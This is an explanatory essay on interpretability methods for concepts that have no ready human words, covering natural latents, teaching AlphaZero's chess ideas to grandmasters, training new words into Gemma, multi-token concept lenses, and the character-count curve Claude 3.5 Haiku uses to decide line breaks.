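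## Handling concepts that have no ready words

The kettle feature is easy to label because readers know what a kettle is. But a network may also use distinctions that readers have no word for. A translator might then choose the nearest familiar word, which would mislead readers, or decide that the feature has no meaning, which could be wrong.

### Two models with different variables

A system can predict well without using any particular set of concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the point that two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions with completely different internal structures. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a variable in one model is guaranteed to be recoverable from another model.

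They imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the predictions with a hidden variable, and Alice's may be nothing like Bob's. Alice's variable, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
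2. Redundancy: you can work out Λ from either part alone, so it survives the loss of the other part. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

With three or more parts, the second condition is stricter, because you must be able to determine Λ from each part alone. The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. Any sizeable region of the gas gives nearly the same reading, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about one region from the details of a distant one.

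If Alice's variable is natural and Bob's meets the first condition, Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers. This is because Bob's variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common, including Alice's variable. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. If both variables are natural, each determines the other, so they are the same concept under two names.

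For example, suppose a drawer holds two coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it in two batches of 100. Alice's variable is which coin was picked. Once she knows the coin, seeing the first batch doesn't help her predict the second. She can also identify the coin almost perfectly from either batch, since the 20% coin gives 50 or more heads only about once in 50 billion batches.

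Bob's variable is the number of heads in the first batch, which also captures everything the two batches have in common. If his number is 83, Alice's value must be "the 80% coin". But nobody can translate in the other direction, because "the 80% coin" isn't enough to work out the number 83. The second batch, which might have 78 heads, isn't enough either, so Bob's variable fails the second condition.

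The result also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, and each batch has 1,000 flips. Carol notes whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her answer, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Someone who knows only the bias therefore has at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

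The guarantee doesn't cover every system, because some have no natural latent. Where one exists, the reader's model of the world must contain the information, but the reader may have no word for it, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, so it doesn't apply if a network predicts better than its readers. Researchers then have to find out by experiment whether people can learn the network's concepts.

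### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves, and it plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked in the network for ideas that human players don't have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

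For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several weaker ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept explains the preference, and they looked for a vector v that satisfies this condition at every step:

v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(weaker line)

Here z is the network's activation. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Of all the vectors that met the conditions, the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which keeps the concept simple. They used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because those were likely to involve ideas AlphaZero learned late in training.

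Many of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some positions that illustrated each concept and tested it on others, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed vectors that AlphaZero's games didn't consistently account for better than human games did. This cut 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

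Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
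| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual calculation across concepts, using the published counts, gives at least 0.3, which is still less than half the gain.

A bigger problem is that no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles for comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though the researchers think players this strong already do. The study did include such a comparison for the AI students, which learned more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones.

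One of the puzzles shows why these ideas are hard to name. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones after it.

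The researchers' best description of the concept is using tactical weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, and they warn that this may not capture it fully. Much good chess fits that description, so it would give a player little help with the next puzzle. Players learned more about this concept from solved examples than they could have from the description.

Examples don't always work either. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a concept about playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected it in a later one because the opponent seemed able to keep an extra pawn. In other cases, players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a more familiar one.

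### Making new words

A concept that comes up often is easier to discuss if it has its own word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that interpretability needs new words because people and machines divide up the world differently. They acknowledge that a long enough description might express any concept. But people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to talk about houses and couldn't form words like "houseboat".

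Proponents of coining new words also think they would reduce wishful thinking about how closely a network's concepts match human ones. OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative and called it the sentiment neuron. A label such as "machine sentiment" would remind readers that what the neuron tracks may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has discovered.

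Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only that word's vector, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. Each training example pairs a request containing the word with one response that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't.

One of their words is an instruction to give varied responses. They told Google's Gemma model to guess a number from 1 to 9. Ten random guesses would include the right number 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 of its guesses would have included the right number only about 20% of the time. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses were much more varied.

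That word conveys a human concept to the model. To convey a concept from the model to humans, researchers trained a word on Gemma's ratings of its own responses, so that it would mean what Gemma considers good. Requests for "extremely good" responses in this sense produced an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, and requests for "extremely not good" ones produced 3.2. Some of the latter were refusals, which showed that Gemma rates its own refusals poorly. The difference in ratings is small, though, and a reader still has to study the responses to learn what the word means.

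A later study tried asking the model for a definition. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained seven words into a small Gemma model, including one for wrong answers and one for flattery. The model answered a dozen questions about each word, and a stronger model turned the answers into an instruction. To test the instruction, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the word. They scored the result by how far it moved the model from its usual behaviour towards that of the training examples:

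score = (result − usual) ÷ (training examples − usual)

The new words scored 92% on average, the instructions 83%, and the best one-word synonyms 39%. The instructions didn't work for every word. A word that made the model overuse "like" scored 103%, but its instruction scored only 32%.

In an informal experiment with a word for single-sentence answers, Gemma offered a surprising synonym, "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed (15.8 − 42.9) ÷ (1.2 − 42.9) = 65% of the gap. It also shortened the median response of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym.

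The word "lack" passes this test even though few people would take it to mean "brief". Passing therefore shows only that a description works on a model, and a translation has to make sense to people. The same problem arises if a verbalizer and a reconstructor develop a private code.

Most of the trained words stand for things that English already expresses well. The closest to a concept without a word was a type of answer to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to its usual answer. After training, prompts containing the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts containing five examples instead. So a model can learn a word for a property that is hard to explain, but people can't use the word until someone works out what those answers have in common.

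### Concepts with names longer than one token

Sometimes a concept has a name but the tool can't produce it. The J-lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and used by Shone and Dunlap to read neurons, lists single tokens, so it can't give a name that takes several. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) give Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model has to identify the object as a black hole to answer "event horizon". At one layer, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but that token alone could equally refer to black coffee.

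Their method, Concept Lens, works in two stages:

1. Take promising tokens from the J-lens list, show the model the original sentence, and let it complete each token into a concept, such as "black hole".
2. Put each candidate into a fixed text that ends with "The capital of France is Paris". Record the activations over that ending and subtract their usual values. What remains is a vector for the candidate, which one can compare with the original activation.

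The second stage prevents a phrase from being chosen just because it is common. As a check, Gong and colleagues split ordinary words in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port", and looked for the whole word whose known vector was closest to the result. The closest match was the original word at least 98% of the time.

The researchers then tested five models on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank sentences, each with an unstated intermediate concept. That concept appeared in the top ten results for at least one layer 36.6% of the time with the J-lens, 54.5% with a newer variant called the R-lens, and 21.7% with an older method that uses a fixed list of 38,400 concepts. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates themselves, Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten 80% to 99% of the time, so the method is much better at ranking the right concept than at generating it.

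Gong and colleagues also replaced one concept's vector with another's inside the model. Depending on the model and the lens, this brought the answer that matches the new concept into the top ten predictions in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with less than 5% for random vectors.

A phrase can reveal a concept that a single token would not. In one pair of logic puzzles, the model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times, although one puzzle contradicted itself. For that puzzle, Concept Lens's top results included "contradiction between the statements". But Concept Lens can find only concepts that the model can name in a few words. If a concept has no such name, Concept Lens will return the name of the nearest concept that has one, and the reader won't be able to tell that the match is inexact.

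### Quantities and curves

Sentences may be a bad way to describe how a network represents a concept, even when readers understand the concept well. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published October 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model receives only a sequence of tokens, so it has to keep track of how many characters they take up, whereas a person can see when a line is nearly full.

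In one example, each line holds 50 characters and the current line has 42. If the next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, the model starts a new line. If the next word is "tin", the model writes it on the same line because it fits.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that track the position in the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so two are usually active at once. The ten features are points along one continuous curve. The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting path that lies almost entirely within six dimensions. A translator could describe each feature accurately in its own sentence and still leave out the curve, which is the main fact.

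The curve matters because of what the model does with it. A simplified version with a circle shows the idea. Put each count i at an angle of 2° × i, and each line width k at 2° × k. An attention head can rotate the first set of points by d characters and then measure how well the two match:

match = cos(2° × (k − i − d))

For a width of 50 and a rotation of 8, the match is perfect at 42 characters (cos 0° = 1) and half as good at 12 (cos 60° = 0.5). The head therefore responds when about eight characters remain, and the same rotation works for any width. If the model stored counts along a straight line, it couldn't do this by rotating them. The real model's extra dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, which makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart.

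The model combines several heads with different rotations, because a single head may respond the same way to 5 remaining characters as to 17. Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the activations. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation for a count of 42 characters with the average activation for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

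An ordinary probe could easily have missed the curve. A linear regression on the residual stream predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, which might suggest that the model stores the count along a line. The sentence "this activation contains the character count" would be true but would not help a reader understand how the next step works. It would also need a margin of error, since the researchers' best probes were typically off by about five characters.

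Describing the curve instead of the features makes the explanation much shorter. Gurnee and colleagues say that splitting a model into many small features imposes a "complexity tax" on the reader. But they needed the features to find the curve. Their earlier probing without features made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The geometric approach also takes a lot of researchers' time and works best for a known quantity, such as a count. Drawing a curve for a concept like irony is much harder because nobody knows what the axis should be.

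### Choosing a sentence, a picture or examples

| What the network represents | What to give the reader | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| something familiar | a sentence | try near misses |
| an amount | a formula or graph, with its margin of error | change the amount and predict the output |
| a shape, or a movement along it | a labelled diagram and the rule for the movement | move the activation along the shape |
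| a pattern that people can recognise but not define | solved examples, including near misses | ask readers to sort new examples |
| an unnamed concept that keeps coming up | a new word, with one of the above as its definition | check that different readers use it in the same way |

A diagram can also mislead. A drawing of the counting curve shows at most three of its six dimensions, so points that look close together may be far apart in the model. The caption should explain what the drawing leaves out.

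The test with new examples is especially useful for features that look meaningless. Some of the features that Kim and colleagues' experts found incoherent may follow a pattern the experts had no concept for, and others may be faults in the dictionary. A translator could show people 20 passages with the words that fire the feature marked, then ask them to sort 20 new ones, half of which fire the feature. Someone who guesses will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A second group should study passages for a different feature, then sort the same 20 new ones, a comparison the chess study lacked. If only the first group does well, the pattern is real and people can learn it, even if none of them can say what it is.

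### Whether models and people converge on the same concepts

The more a network's concepts differ from ours, the more often a translator will need these methods. Some people expect the difference to shrink as models improve. In a few years, models have gone from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing poetry and working code, which suggests that they share more and more of our concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell think different minds normally converge to a large degree on the same concepts. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of possible meanings, and that list must resemble other people's. Researchers have found many recognisable concepts inside neural networks and have successfully merged parts of different networks. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues (2024) as further evidence that separately trained networks develop similar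 representations. Natural latents may explain this convergence, because a variable that shows up in many parts of the world is useful to any system that has to predict one part from another.

Chess is a cleaner test of whether a network can develop human concepts on its own, because a language model could have copied them from our writing. AlphaZero trained without human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that simple regressions could recover many human chess concepts from its activations. This is strong evidence that the game itself leads different players to some of the same ideas, though recovering a concept this way doesn't show that the network uses it.

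Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have narrowed only because machines were catching up with us, and that machines will have concepts we lack once they overtake us. AlphaGo seemed to have such concepts in 2016, when it played a move against Lee Sedol that no expert expected. Hewitt and colleagues also point to prompts in which changing one meaningless word completely changes a model's response, for reasons that people can't follow. These prompts show that models and people differ on some unusual inputs, but not that they differ on ordinary ones.

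The results for "lack" complicate the argument for convergence. Two models shared a meaning that people don't, so agreement among models isn't enough to show that they share our meanings. However, both models came from Google and may have learned this meaning through similar training.

The two sides are partly talking about different concepts. AlphaZero has many of the concepts in chess books and probably some that aren't in any of them. A language model is likely to have our concepts for kettles and kitchens, because so much of its training text depends on them. We should expect more unnamed concepts where a model is better than people, or where its input is very different from ours, as in the line-breaking example. Translators will probably meet more of these concepts as AI systems overtake people at more tasks.
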